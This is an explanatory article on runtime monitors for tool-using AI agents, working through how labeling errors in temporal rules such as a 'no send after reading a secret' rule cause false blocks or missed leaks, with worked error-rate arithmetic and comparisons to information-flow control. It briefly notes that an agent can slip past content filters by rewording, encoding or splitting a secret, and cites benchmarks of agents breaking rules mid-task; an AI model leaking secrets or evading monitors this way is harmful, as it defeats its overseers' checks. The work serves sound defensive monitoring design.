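# How labeling errors become wrong verdicts in temporal rules for AI agents

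## What do a labeler, a temporal rule and a verdict each do, and which error rates matter?

An AI agent is a language model connected to tools, which are functions that read a file, run a command, query a database or send a message. The model chooses a tool and its arguments, ordinary software carries out the call, and the result goes back to the model, which chooses the next call. A long task can take hundreds of these steps. Many of the limits developers put on agents concern the order of the steps. For example, reading a file that holds a password can be harmless, and so can posting a message, but posting a message after reading the password may leak it.

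Runtime verification checks such requirements while a system runs. It uses a monitor, a program that follows an execution step by step and compares the steps so far with a written rule. *Runtime Verification* (Bollig, 2026) contrasts this with model checking, which explores a complete model of the system in advance. A monitor needs only the run it is checking, so it also works on a system that nobody can model reliably. For an agent, developers place the monitor between the agent's model and its tools, where it can stop a tool call before it runs. They write the rules in temporal logic, a notation for statements about the order of events.

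A temporal rule takes yes/no facts as input, such as "this call read a secret". A labeler extracts those facts from file contents and command lines, and it will sometimes get them wrong. Because the rule's state persists through the session, one wrong fact near the start can determine what happens to a message two hours later.

### From a session to a verdict

Suppose a developer asks a coding agent to fix a failing test and report back. The agent reads files, runs commands and then posts a message to the team's channel. Each step, usually a tool call and its result, is an event, and the ordered list of events in one session is the trace. An atomic proposition is a yes/no statement about one event. This example needs two. `send` is true when the call transmits something to other people or systems, and `read_secret` is true when the call shows the agent a password, access token or similar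 secret.

The labeler decides whether an atomic proposition holds at an event. It can be a pattern match on file names, a trained classifier, a second language model or a database lookup. *Formal Methods Meet LLMs* (Alamdari, Klassen and McIlraith, 2026) defines it as a function from the history of inputs and outputs to the set of propositions that hold, and counts unit tests and human feedback among the possible labelers. Labeling was simpler in older work. The NASA tool that Havelund and Rosu describe in *Synthesizing Monitors for Safety Properties* inserted code into a Java program to report when conditions on the program's variables changed, so a label was the value of an expression. A labeler for an AI agent may instead have to judge whether a 300-line log contains a live access token.

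A monitor also decides the two propositions at different times. It can test a call's arguments before the call runs, but it can test the result only after the tool returns (Xiao, Liu and Nuzzo, 2026, *Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts*). A `send` is visible in the call itself. A `read_secret` often shows up only in the result, when the agent already has the secret, so a rule against leaks has to act on the later send.

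The monitor uses the labels to compute a verdict of allow, block or undecided for each proposed action. A verdict can be undecided when the labeler abstains, returning "unknown" instead of yes or no. When a monitor has no usable answer, it fails closed if it blocks the action and fails open if it allows it.

### Rules that look backwards

Past-time linear temporal logic adds a few operators to ordinary "and", "or" and "not". Each one gives a true or false value at the current event, using only that event and earlier ones. Ulus (2026), in *Reelay*, a monitoring framework, gives the standard readings:

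- `previous(p)`: p held at the event just before this one. "The agent ran the tests immediately before this commit."
- `once(p)`: p held at this event or at some earlier one. "The customer has approved the refund at some point in the session."
- `p since q`: q held at some event, and p has held from then until now. "Nobody has edited the file since the tests last passed."
- `always(p)`: p has held at every event so far. "Every command has run inside the project folder."

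These operators are cheap to compute because each can be updated from its own last value. Havelund and Rosu write them as recursions that look one step back. For "once", with t as the position in the trace:

once(p) at t = (p at t) or (once(p) at t − 1)

Before the first event the value is false. The monitor therefore stores one bit per temporal operator, however long the session runs.

The rule for the rest of the discussion is

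`always(send → not once(read_secret))`

where the arrow means "implies". In words: whenever the agent sends something, no event up to and including that one has read a secret. Rosu (2012), in *On Safety Properties and Their Monitoring*, shows that rules of this shape, an "always" around a condition on the past, are precisely the safety properties. A breach of such a rule happens at a definite event, and at that event a monitor can step in.

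One "yes" for `read_secret` makes the "once" bit true, and nothing in the formula can make it false again. A monitor in that condition is latched. The event whose label caused it is the witness event. Here is a short session in which the labeler makes one mistake:

| Event | What the agent does | Correct `read_secret` | Labeler's `read_secret` | `once(read_secret)` | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
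| 1 | reads the project's README | no | no | false | allow |
| 2 | runs the tests | no | no | false | allow |
| 3 | opens a settings template with placeholder passwords | no | yes | true | allow |
| 4 | runs the tests again | no | no | true | allow |
| 5 | posts "tests pass" to the team channel | no | no | true | block |

The verdict at event 5 is a false block, because the rule would have allowed the action if the labels had been correct. If event 3 were instead a command that printed a deployment log containing a live access token, and the labeler returned "no", the monitor would allow the message at event 5. This would be a missed violation, because the rule would have blocked the message if the labels had been correct.

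The labeler's error rates are separate from the verdict's. The false positive rate, α, is the probability that the labeler returns "yes" at an event where the proposition is false. The false negative rate, β, is the probability that it returns "no" where the proposition is true. Whether a labeling error causes a false block or a missed violation depends on the rule, so α is not always the rate of false blocks, nor β the rate of missed violations. The running rule forbids an earlier event, but many agent policies require one, as in "no deletion without an earlier approval". Under that policy, a false "yes" on the approval lets a forbidden deletion through, and a false "no" blocks a legitimate one.

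### What a correctness proof covers

A wrong verdict can start in the rule, in the labels or in the monitor's logic.

A rule may fail to express what people wanted. The rule in the running example blocks the message "tests pass" after a genuine secret read, even when the message contains nothing secret. A developer may find that too strict, but it is not a false block in the sense above, because correct labels give the same verdict. Real policies can also be too strict. *LeanGuard* (Sankar, Ganguly and colleagues, 2026) checks agents' tool calls against policies written in Lean, a language for machine-checked proofs. On a customer-service benchmark, 164 calls were blocked only by two rules that were stricter than the benchmark's own policy. Letting a language model draft the rules adds more errors. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026), a survey, reports one benchmark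 on which only 24.8% to 34.2% of translations from plain language into a formal planning language kept their meaning. That is a single benchmark, and a planning language is not temporal logic, so the figure can't be used to estimate how often a model would get a one-line rule like the one in the running example wrong.

The monitor's logic is much more reliable. In *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents*, Kekatos, Lekidis and colleagues (2026) fed 483 recorded attack sequences to four monitors, one of which has a machine-checked proof of correctness, and all four flagged the same 347. Sankar and colleagues prove that, for every possible history, their evaluator returns "true" exactly when the history satisfies a separately written temporal semantics.

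Agreement among monitors cannot expose a wrong label, though, because they all read the same labels. Kekatos and colleagues found wrong labels in another set of recordings, where their labeler matched keywords. The keyword "ack", meant to detect approvals, also matched the names of unrelated Slack tools, and the labeler marked functions that only fetch or list data as approvals or payments. When the researchers excluded these cases, without changing any rule or monitor, detection of successful attacks rose from 61.6% to 70.1%, and the share of harmless runs that set off a rule fell from 31.7% to 29.3%.

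Alamdari and colleagues prove that their monitoring algorithm is sound if the labeling function is perfect, meaning that it "never assigns incorrect propositions and it assigns all relevant propositions" (α = β = 0 in the notation above). Soundness means that if the monitor reports a violation, no continuation of the session can satisfy the rule, and if it reports satisfaction, no continuation can violate it. They leave the monitor out of a later experiment on synthetic traces because with correct labels "it makes no mistakes", and they list labeling errors among the paper's limitations. With an imperfect labeler, the theorem guarantees only that the verdict is right for the labels the monitor received.

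LeanGuard's guarantee holds only if the observations faithfully reflect the real environment and every consequential tool call passes through the monitor. To meet the first condition, Sankar and colleagues' system takes facts from the application's own database, never accepts text inside a tool's output as evidence, and denies the call when a lookup fails. For a proposition like "this order belongs to this customer", that probably brings α and β close to zero. Consent is harder to establish, since it requires turning a free-form conversation into a record that the customer agreed. The proof doesn't cover that step, which a separate model call performed in the experiments. When the researchers audited 88 episodes that a language-model judge had flagged despite the guard, they found that incorrectly generated confirmation evidence was among the causes.

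`read_secret` looks more like consent than like ownership of an order, because no database lists every file and log line where a token might appear. Sometimes the labeler doesn't receive the information it needs at all. Bollig gives the example of a system whose faulty and healthy runs look identical to the observer, so no monitor could tell them apart. A labeler that reads command lines but not their output likewise can't detect a token that appears only in the output.

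### Per event, per send, per session

The numerical examples from here on use the same values, chosen for easy arithmetic and not measured on any system. A session has 200 events, which is realistic for current agents, since Sankar and colleagues cap their customer-service episodes at 240 steps. The labeler for `read_secret` has α = 0.5% and β = 8%. The agent truly reads a secret in 2% of sessions.

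A vendor could describe this labeler as 99.5% accurate per event. Suppose that 50 sessions contain 10,000 events, and only one of those events reads a secret. The labeler makes about 50 errors, nearly all of them false positives. A labeler that always answered "no" would make one error, for an accuracy of 99.99%, but would never catch a secret. Accuracy per event favors labelers that rarely answer "yes" when secrets are this rare, which is a good reason to report α and β separately.

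Even when α and β are known, the error rate depends on whether errors are counted per event, per send or per session. Suppose an agent sends messages at events 50, 120, 160 and 200 of a clean 200-event session, and the labeler returns a false "yes" at event 100. The labeler has made one error in 200 events, or 0.5%, but the monitor has blocked three of the four legitimate messages, and the only session has gone wrong. An α of 0.5% produces on average one false "yes" in every clean session of 200 events, and if the errors are independent, about 63% of such sessions contain at least one.

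Systems also differ in what they count as an event. Xiao and colleagues attach a tool's result to the call that produced it, so the pair takes up one position in the trace. Kekatos and colleagues drop the calls that no rule mentions, and in one of their examples four recorded calls become two events. Alamdari and colleagues allow each sentence of a model's output to be a step. A labeler that runs on every sentence has far more chances to err in the same session than one that runs on every call, so a value of α is hard to interpret without the system's definition of an event.

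Counts per send also depend on how the agent reacts to a block. In the LeanGuard experiments, one small model kept retrying, so it made 271 blocked calls while attempting only 141 distinct actions. When the system told it which rule had failed, it made 144 blocked calls and attempted 104 distinct actions. The policy and the monitor's logic were the same in both arms.

Published results mix these units. Without a guard, the agents that Sankar and colleagues tested executed at least 33 forbidden calls, in 28 of 1,390 episodes. In another of their runs, the guard blocked 104 calls in 65 of 400 episodes. Xiao and colleagues replayed recorded sessions from 23 models and report false positives per safe trace. The rate was below 1% for 19 of the models, and the highest was 4.5%. In Kekatos and colleagues' study, the rules flagged 36 of 123 harmless runs (29.3%), but this higher rate doesn't measure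 labeling error. Their rules require an earlier approval, and the recordings contain no approval events, so an ordinary bank transfer triggers the rule even when every label matches the record.

For the running rule, false blocks are best counted per session, because a latched monitor blocks every later send in that session. Missed violations should be counted as a share of the sessions in which the agent actually read a secret and then sent something. With the illustrative values, those are at most 2% of all sessions, so a labeler that caught nothing would still have a missed-violation rate of at most 2% if the rate were computed over all sessions.

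## Why does one false "read a secret" block every later send?

The monitor for the running rule computes its stored bit at each event as (`read_secret` now) or (`once` before). While the bit is false, the labeler's answer decides the new value. After a single "yes", the bit stays true whatever the labeler answers later, even if that "yes" was wrong.

Some other past-time operators can become false again after being true. In Havelund and Rosu's recursion, `p since q` is true now if q is true now, or if p is true now and the whole formula was true one event earlier. An event where p is false therefore makes the formula false, unless q holds at that same event. Havelund and Rosu show that `once(q)` is the same formula as `true since q`. Because the constant `true` is never false, no later event can make `once(q)` false after it becomes true. Adding a reset or a time window to the rule lets the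 condition become false again. Time windows need more memory because, according to *Multi-Property Temporal Logic Monitoring* (2026), a timed operator must store a set of marked time points as well as its last value.

The bit also doesn't record which event set it, so a developer who wants to know why the monitor blocked a message needs a separate log of that event.

### One wrong label in ten events

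The labeler is right on nine of the ten events in the session below. At event 4, it mistakes a made-up access key in a sample file for a real one. The last column gives the verdicts of a simpler rule, `always(not read_secret)`, which forbids reading secrets and checks only the current call. The table assumes that the agent takes the same steps under both rules.

| Event | What the agent does | Labeler's `read_secret` | Bit before | Bit after | Verdict, rule with `once` | Verdict, `always(not read_secret)` |
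|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | opens the bug report | no | false | false | allow | allow |
| 2 | posts "looking into it" | no | false | false | allow | allow |
| 3 | opens the failing test | no | false | false | allow | allow |
| 4 | opens a sample file with a made-up key | yes (wrong) | false | true | allow | block |
| 5 | edits a function | no | true | true | allow | allow |
| 6 | asks a colleague a question | no | true | true | block | allow |
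| 7 | runs the tests | no | true | true | allow | allow |
| 8 | pushes the fix to a shared repository | no | true | true | block | allow |
| 9 | runs the tests again | no | true | true | allow | allow |
| 10 | posts "fixed" to the team channel | no | true | true | block | allow |

After the error at event 4, the labeler labels the next six events correctly, but the monitor still blocks all three remaining sends. The number of blocked sends depends on where the error falls. The same error would have blocked four sends at event 1 and only one at event 9.

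Under the simpler rule, the same wrong label blocks only one action, the opening of the sample file. In this case the labeler has to decide before the call runs, for instance from the file name. The monitor stores nothing, so the correct "no" at event 5 is enough to let that event through.

To guard against leaks, a developer could also write a rule that checks only the current call, looking for secrets in the outgoing message. A labeler that wrongly flags 0.5% of clean messages would then block 0.5% of them. But an agent can get past this rule by rewording, encoding or splitting a secret before sending it. Kravchenko, Liventsev and colleagues (2026), in *APPA*, a system that checks agents' tool calls against security policies, point out that content filters remain vulnerable to paraphrase. A rule with `once` doesn't depend on recognizing the secret in the message, but it latches, so one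 false "read a secret" label blocks every later send.

### How quickly clean sessions latch

Take a session in which the agent never reads a secret. The monitor stays unlatched only if the labeler returns "no" at every event. The probability of a correct "no" at one event is 1 − α. If errors at different events are independent, the probability of n correct answers in a row is (1 − α)^n, so the probability that a clean session has latched after n events is

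P(latched after n events) = 1 − (1 − α)^n

| α per event | n = 50 | n = 100 | n = 200 | n = 500 | n = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 0.5% | 1.0% | 2.0% | 4.9% | 9.5% |
| 0.1% | 4.9% | 9.5% | 18.1% | 39.4% | 63.2% |
| 0.5% | 22.2% | 39.4% | 63.3% | 91.8% | 99.3% |
| 1% | 39.5% | 63.4% | 86.6% | 99.3% | over 99.9% |

A labeler with α = 0.1% over 1,000 events gives the same 63% as the running example, because the average number of false positives per session, αn, is 1 in both cases. For small α, the formula is very close to 1 − e^(−αn), so the result depends almost entirely on αn.

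A pilot on short tasks can therefore understate how often clean sessions latch. With the 0.5% labeler, about one in five clean 50-event sessions will latch, compared with about nine in ten clean 500-event sessions.

The n in the formula counts only events at which the labeler could return "yes". If ordinary code can confirm that 150 of the 200 calls never show the agent any file contents, the labeler needs to judge only the other 50, and the share of clean sessions that latch falls from 63% to 22%. Filtering out calls this way may well be easier than building a better labeler.

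The average wait until the first false "yes", W, satisfies W = 1 + (1 − α)W, because the monitor processes one event and, with probability 1 − α, the labeler answers correctly and the wait starts over. Solving for W gives 1/α. In the running example, W is 200 events, the length of the whole session. Most clean sessions latch sooner, half of them by event 139, because a few very long waits pull the average up.

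For some rules, false negatives cause the same problem. Havelund and Rosu show that `always(p)` over the past is the same as `not once(not p)`. If the rule is "every command has run inside the project folder", one wrong "no" makes the condition false for the rest of the session, so β replaces α in the formula. With β = 8%, 57% of sessions that obeyed the rule throughout would be wrongly judged to have broken it by the tenth command.

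### The share of sends lost

The probability that a session latches says little about how much work the agent loses, because sends made before the false "yes" go through. A send at event k fails if the labeler returned a false "yes" at any event from 1 to k, which has probability 1 − (1 − α)^k. If sends fall at random positions in the session, the share of them that the monitor blocks is the average of that expression over k = 1 to n:

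share of sends blocked = 1 − (1 − α) × (1 − (1 − α)^n) / (αn)

In the running example, the monitor would block 1 − 0.995 × 0.633 / 1, or 37%, of sends. With a better labeler at α = 0.1%, it would block 9.4% of sends over 200 events. That is about half the 18.1% share of clean sessions that latch, because a rare false positive falls on average halfway through the session and so blocks about half of its sends.

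The 37% average loss is not typical of individual sessions. In the running example, 37% of clean sessions lose no sends, and the other 63% lose 58% of their sends on average. The two 37% figures match only because αn is 1 in this example.

Assuming that sends occur at random positions also favors the monitor. Many agents work for a long time and then report, so their most important send is the last one. If the agent's only message comes at event 200, the monitor blocks it in 63% of clean sessions.

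### How good the labeler has to be

A developer will usually start from a target, for example that at most 5% of clean sessions may latch. Call the target δ. Setting 1 − (1 − α)^n equal to δ and solving for α gives

α = 1 − (1 − δ)^(1/n) ≈ δ/n

For δ = 5% and 200 events, the exact limit is 0.0256% and the approximation gives 0.025%, or one false "yes" in about 4,000 clean events. The labeler in the running example would need an error rate twenty times lower. At 1,000 events, the limit drops to 0.005%, or one in 20,000. Doubling the session length halves the error rate a developer can tolerate, so a labeler that is accurate enough for one agent may not be accurate enough for another that works five times as long.

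Unlike the exact formula, the approximation δ/n doesn't require errors to be independent. The probability of at least one false "yes" in a session is at most the sum of the probabilities at each event, nα, so keeping α at or below δ/n keeps the session rate at or below δ. In practice, a labeler that misreads a file once will probably misread it again, and such repeated errors make the session rate lower than the exact formula predicts.

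To be 95% confident that a labeler's α is below 0.025%, a tester needs about 12,000 clean events without one false "yes", again assuming independent errors. That is 60 clean sessions of 200 events in which the monitor never latches.

### Information-flow control has the same algebra

Security researchers encountered one-way bits long before AI agents existed. Information-flow control (IFC) attaches a marking such as "public" or "secret" to each piece of data and passes it on to whatever a program computes from that data. Before anything leaves the system, IFC checks whether its marking allows it to go to the recipient. Researchers call these markings security labels, and they describe how sensitive data is, whereas the labeler's yes/no labels describe events.

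*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) applies IFC to agents. It describes a basic planner, the part of an agent that passes messages between the model and the tools. This planner keeps one security label for the whole conversation history. When a new message arrives, the planner joins the message's label to the stored one, and the join of "public" and "secret" is "secret". If "secret" is true and "public" is false, this is the recurrence for `once`. Costa and colleagues call it a fundamental limitation that one confidential tool result immediately restricts which tools the agent may call afterward. Their improved planner stores such a result in a variable that the model can pass on by name without seeing the contents, so the history's label doesn't rise.

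A security label can also be a set of permitted readers, and joining two labels keeps only the readers they share. If one document is open to Ana, Ben and Chloe and another to Ben, Chloe and Dev, a summary of both may go only to Ben and Chloe. A mistake in this kind of label blocks only some sends. If a tool wrongly marks a public file as readable by Ben alone, later messages to Ben still go out, but messages to anyone else are blocked.

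*Language-Based Information-Flow Security*, a survey by Sabelfeld and Myers (2003), explains why a security label must not simply drop again after a while. Suppose a public variable starts at 0, and a program sets it to 1 only if a secret bit is 1. When the secret bit is 0, the program makes no assignment, so a check on assignments has nothing to stop. Yet anyone who sees that the public variable is still 0 has learned the secret. A mechanism that watches only the running program can prevent this by treating everything after the branch as secret. Security labels then rise and never fall. Sabelfeld and Myers judge that this effect, known as label creep, makes dynamic labeling "too restrictive to be generally useful". An agent that has printed an access token is in the same position as the program, since its later choice of words, or its choice to send nothing, may depend on what it saw.

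Sabelfeld and Myers favored analyzing the program's text in advance. An analysis can prove that a statement after the branch runs regardless of the secret, and the security label can then be lowered. An agent has no such text to analyze, because no code describes what happens inside a call to a language model, as Xu, Li and colleagues observe in *Sightline* (2026). *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026), a position paper from researchers at Google, NVIDIA and several universities, concludes that for now a system can only assume that a model's output carries the security labels of all its inputs. After enough steps, every piece of data carries every label, which the paper calls label explosion.

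Kravchenko and colleagues turn the algebra into a theorem. In APPA a security label is a pair, the set of people allowed to read the data and a trust level. Each tool result contributes a pair. The system combines pairs by intersecting the reader sets and taking the lower trust level, an operation written ∧. Their Collapse proposition says that a session that starts with label L₀ and receives contributions a₁ to aₙ ends with

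L₀ ∧ a₁ ∧ a₂ ∧ … ∧ aₙ

The proof is a short induction. With no contributions the label is L₀, and each new one intersects one more set and takes one more minimum. Both operations are associative, so one running value replaces the whole history. For a one-bit label the proposition reduces to

once(p) after n events = p₁ or p₂ or … or pₙ

The state does not record the order of the events or how many times the labeler returned "yes", so a session with one false "yes" ends in the same state as a session with forty.

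Under Proposition 2 in *APPA*, a label can tighten only finitely many times. A one-bit label can tighten only once, so after the first false "yes", later ones have no further effect. Under Theorem 5, if the system blocks a call because the session's label is too restrictive for the recipient, no sequence of further reads will clear the block. Something outside the algebra has to intervene, such as a person who approves that one call or a registered tool that strips the sensitive part from the data.

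Kravchenko and colleagues also measured what happens without such exits, using Bench-Corp, their benchmark of 20 multistep office scenarios in which permissions narrow as the work goes on. With the full system, an agent running on GPT-5.6 Luna completed 176 of 200 runs (88%). Completion fell to 35.0% when they removed the remedy plans, which tell a blocked agent what would clear the block, and to 56.5% when they removed only the side sessions, in which the agent can read sensitive material without affecting its main session. No attack succeeded in either case. They designed these tasks to need recovery, so agents with shorter jobs would lose less. The system takes each tool's declared security label as accurate, so the lost runs come from the accumulation of correct labels. A false label would enter the same intersection and leave the agent stuck in the same way.

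### Splitting the work among agents

If each agent has its own memory, a secret read by one need not restrict the others. *The Limits of Information-Flow Control Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (Gregory, Domico and colleagues, 2026) tested how far this helps in a simulation that ran no language model. Each task was a random graph of tool calls, some of which needed the output of others, and each call belonged to one agent. Sensitive calls raised the security label of the agent that made them. An agent that received context from another took the higher of their two labels, and labels never went down.

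The researchers defined utility loss as the share of tool calls that introduce a high label or run under one. They compared four standard communication layouts and five random ones with an ideal layout for each task, which connects two agents only if one needs the other's output. The main comparison used five agents and 1,000 tasks of 20 calls each, with ten million simulated runs per layout.

With four sensitive calls per task, a star layout, where everything passes through a central agent, lost about 5 percentage points more utility than the ideal layout. A hierarchy lost about 4 points more and a ring about 3, while a mesh, where every agent can talk to every other, matched the ideal. Across the nine fixed layouts, those with a larger share of the possible direct links lost less utility (rank correlation −0.96). Direct links help because context that travels through an intermediate agent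 also raises that agent's label. Adding agents reduced the loss too, though in dense layouts the number of links to monitor grew quadratically. Giving the sensitive tools to a few dedicated agents also helped. But even the ideal layout lost utility, so Gregory and colleagues conclude that system design can't replace a way of lowering labels.

Nine layouts are a small sample for a correlation, and a call counts as lost whenever it runs under a high label, although a rule like the one in the running example would block only sends. The mechanism still applies to false labels, because the join treats wrong and right labels the same way. Suppose four agents split the 200 events of the running example equally and exchange nothing. The chance that at least one of them latches is still 63%, but the share of sends blocked falls from 37% to 12%, because each false "yes" now affects only one agent's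 50 events. If the agents do exchange context, a latched agent passes its bit on, and part of that gain disappears.

### Label creep or a false label?

A refusal caused by creep looks the same to the user as one caused by a labeling error, because in both cases the agent can't post a harmless message and the monitor gives the same reason. The two problems need different repairs.

| | Did the agent read a secret? | Does the message depend on it? | Is it a false block? | What would help |
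|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leak stopped | yes | yes | no | nothing needed |
| Label creep | yes | no | no, correct labels give the same verdict | a narrower rule, or tracking what each message uses |
| False latch | no | no | yes | a labeler with a lower α |

How often each case occurs depends heavily on how often agents read secrets. In 1,000 sessions of the running example, 20 include a secret read and 980 are clean. By event 200 the monitor has latched in about 620 of the clean sessions and about 19 of the 20 with a secret read, so in 97% of latched sessions the agent has read no secret. A labeler twenty times better, at α = 0.025%, would still latch about 48 clean sessions and about 18 with a secret read. For this agent, work on the labeler comes first. But if a coding agent opens a credentials file at the start of every job, its monitor latches correctly right away, so even a perfect labeler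 would unblock none of its messages.

A log of witness events lets a developer tell the cases apart. If the monitor stores the position of the first "yes" next to the bit, a reviewer can open that event and see whether it showed the agent a secret. It is harder to determine whether the message depends on the secret. Xu and colleagues studied this kind of dependence in calls to language models from 2,103 families of open-source repositories. They found that 12–14% of the inputs that programs inserted into prompts never reached the output, because the model ignored them, lacked the context to use them or refused the request. A system that marks every output with every input's security label therefore spreads 12–14% of those labels unnecessarily at each call, and a long session makes hundreds of calls.

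Sightline, a tool by Xu and colleagues, runs the model once over a recorded call and measures the attention from the output to each input. It learned from labeled examples which attention patterns mean that the model used an input. When set to miss about 1% of the inputs that reached the output, it correctly dropped 43.9–65.6% of those that didn't, depending on the model. In a test with an agent under IFC, it removed about half of the label creep.

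The tool drops a security label without checking whether the label was right, so it would probably also unblock some of the messages that a false label holds up, though Xu and colleagues didn't test this. A message that uses the misread file would stay blocked. For example, if the agent in the ten-event session posts a summary of the sample file with the made-up key, the summary depends on that file and inherits its false "yes".

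## When does a missed label become a missed violation?

Suppose the agent reads a secret at event 80 of 200 and the labeler returns "no". The monitor's bit stays false, and if the labeler makes no other mistake, the monitor allows every later send. With one true read before the send, the monitor misses the violation with probability β, which is 8% in the running example.

A second read gives the labeler another chance. If the agent opens a credentials file at event 80 and prints an access token at event 130, the bit is still false at event 200 only if the labeler missed both. When the misses are independent, the probability is 8% of 8%, or 0.64%. For m true reads before the send,

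P(bit still false) = β^m

and a third read brings it down to 0.05%. Independence is as doubtful here as it was for false positives. Only reads before the send count, too. A message sent at event 100 still has an 8% chance of getting through, whatever the labeler returns at event 130.

Because `once` is an "or" over all events so far, one false "yes" is enough to make it wrongly true, but it is wrongly false only if the labeler misses every true read. Most sessions contain few secret reads and many clean events, so the false positives `once` adds usually matter more than the false negatives it prevents.

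### False latches hide misses

The formula β^m leaves out false positives at other events. Take a session with one true read and a single send at event 200. The send gets through only if the labeler misses the read and also returns "no" at the other 199 events:

P(missed violation) = β × (1 − α)^199 = 0.08 × 0.369 ≈ 3.0%

This calculation is a simple case of a general method. *Leveraging Classification Metrics for Quantitative System-Level Analysis with Temporal Logic Specifications* (Badithela, Wongpiromsarn and Murray, 2021) computes the probability that a system satisfies a temporal formula from its classifier's confusion matrix, which records how often the classifier gives each label to each true class. The paper models the system as a Markov chain, a set of states with fixed probabilities of moving between them. For the running rule, the chain has two states, unlatched and latched. A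 clean event moves the monitor from unlatched to latched with probability α, a true read does so with probability 1 − β, and no event moves it back. Multiplying the probabilities of staying unlatched at each event gives the formula above.

The monitor's 3% missed-violation rate is lower than the labeler's 8% miss rate only because of other mistakes. In about five of every eight sessions where the labeler missed the read, the monitor had latched on something harmless, such as a settings template, and stopped the leak by accident.

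A labeler that ignores its input would get the same kind of credit. Suppose a random number generator returns "yes" at 0.5% of events. The monitor would then stop the final send in 63% of the sessions with a secret read, and also in 63% of the clean ones. What the labeler contributes is the difference between those two rates, which works out as

(1 − α)^199 × (1 − α − β)

The difference is zero for the random generator, 34 percentage points for the labeler in the running example, and 88 points for a labeler with α = 0.025% and the same β. The last labeler is the best of the three, but it misses 7.6% of violations at event 200 because fewer accidental alarms make up for its missed labels. Comparing monitors only on session-level misses would favor the noisier one.

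The accidental protection also disappears when someone investigates the block. If the one true read falls at a random position in the session, a false "yes" comes before it in about 37% of cases. A reviewer who opens only the first witness event sees placeholder passwords, concludes that the block is a mistake and releases the message. Logging every "yes" helps only if the labeler caught the later true read, because a missed read has no entry in the log.

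### How many blocks are right?

When a send is blocked, a developer can use Bayes' rule to calculate the probability that the agent really read a secret. The inputs are the share of sessions with a true read (π), the share of those sessions that latch (s) and the share of clean sessions that latch (f).

P(secret read, given a latch) = πs / (πs + (1 − π)f)

With π = 2%, s = 97% and f = 63%, the result is 3.0%, which matches the earlier count, where the agent had read no secret in 97% of latched sessions. The probability that the agent had read a secret was already 2% before the monitor blocked anything, so the block gives the developer very little new information.

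Axelsson (1999), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, made this argument about software that searches computer logs for signs of a break-in. The base-rate fallacy is judging an alarm by the detector's accuracy while ignoring how rare the thing it detects is. Axelsson imagined a small office network that produces 100,000 events a day, two of them intrusions. A detector that catches both and raises a false alarm once in 100,000 events produces about one false alarm a day, so two-thirds of its alarms are real. At one false alarm in 1,000 events, it produces about 100 false alarms a day, and only 2% of its alarms are real. Missed intrusions matter much less, because at the lower false alarm rate, a drop in detection from 100% to 70% lowers the share of real alarms only from 66% to 58%.

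The same is true of the running example. A labeler that never missed a secret (β = 0) would raise the share of blocks that are correct from 3.0% to 3.1%, while halving α would raise it to 4.7%. The table assumes one send at event 200, at most one true read and β = 8%.

| α per event | Clean sessions that latch | Violations missed | Right blocks if 0.2% of sessions read a secret | Right blocks if 2% do | Right blocks if 20% do |
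|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 63% | 3.0% | 0.3% | 3.0% | 28% |
| 0.1% | 18% | 6.6% | 1.0% | 9.5% | 56% |
| 0.025% | 4.9% | 7.6% | 3.7% | 28% | 83% |
| 0.01% | 2.0% | 7.8% | 8.5% | 49% | 92% |

Only 1.8% of the labeler's "yes" answers are correct when counted per event, compared with 3.0% per session, because several false answers in one session produce a single latch. So the latch is not the reason correct blocks are so rare.

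Most sessions that the monitor allows are clean, but this is also weak evidence that the monitor works. In the running example, 99.8% of allowed sessions are clean, and 98% would be clean even if the monitor never blocked anything.

Axelsson expected security staff to learn to ignore all alarms if few of them were real. In the longer journal version, *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (2000), Axelsson noted that nobody had tested this on security staff, and relied on studies of operators in power stations and factories. Those studies suggested that most people lose faith in a device well before half of its alarms are false.

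Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), an announcement about the company's coding agent, describes an experiment that comes close to testing how well people review blocked actions. In it, 1,053 paid testers worked through coding sessions with permission prompts, and the experimenters replaced one prompt in each session with a clearly dangerous command. The testers rejected it 13.6% of the time, and the rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Engineers guarding their own systems may do better, since the testers had nothing of their own at stake and Anthropic was making the case for its automatic classifier. Still, if a person has to review every block and 97% of blocks are wrong, they will probably approve some of the actions that were rightly blocked.

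The same arithmetic applies to detectors built for AI agents. In *StepShield* (2026), a benchmark of agents that break rules partway through a task, 8.1% of the test runs contain a violation. A language model acting as judge caught 95.4% of these runs and wrongly flagged 5.6% of the others, so about 60% of its alerts were right. A pattern-matching guard caught 86% but also flagged 78% of the harmless runs, so only 8.9% of its alerts were right, hardly better than flagging runs at random. If only 2% of runs contained a violation and the judge's error rates stayed the same, about 26% of its alerts would be right.

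How often a detector raises false alerts also depends on the kind of harmless run. *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (2026) describes a detector that scores a random attacked run above a random harmless one 88% of the time. When 2% of runs were attacked and the threshold was set to catch 80% of the attacks, only 7.6% of its alerts were correct. That figure would have been 11.7% if all the harmless runs had been ordinary ones, and 3.9% if all had been harder cases. For `read_secret`, the harder cases are presumably sample keys, test fixtures and settings templates. A team whose repositories contain many of these should expect a higher α than a general benchmark suggests.

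*PreAct-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for predicting a model's unethical actions before it takes them, counts a monitor as informative if it misses at most 25% of bad cases and at least 70% of its alerts are right when 8% of cases are bad. A monitor exactly at both limits wrongly flags 2.8% of harmless cases. If each case is a 200-event session and the monitor latches, α has to be about 0.014%, one thirty-fifth of the value in the running example.

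### Rules that need an earlier "yes"

A "yes" can also permit later actions, as in the rule against deletion without an earlier approval. The same kind of rule for payments is

`always(pay → once(approved))`

The rule requires that whenever the agent makes a payment, someone has approved it earlier in the session. The formula for the stored bit is the same, so one false "approved" label lets every later payment pass the check.

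Suppose the labeler for `approved` also has α = 0.5% and β = 8% and runs on every event. If nobody approves anything and the agent tries to pay at event 200, the payment has a 63% chance of going through. With the same error rates, longer sessions lead to more missed violations under this rule and more false blocks under the rule about secrets.

False blocks, however, become easy to recover from. If the labeler misses an approval, the agent can ask again. If the errors are independent, the chance that the labeler misses both answers is 0.64%. An agent latched on a false `read_secret` label can't recover by asking again.

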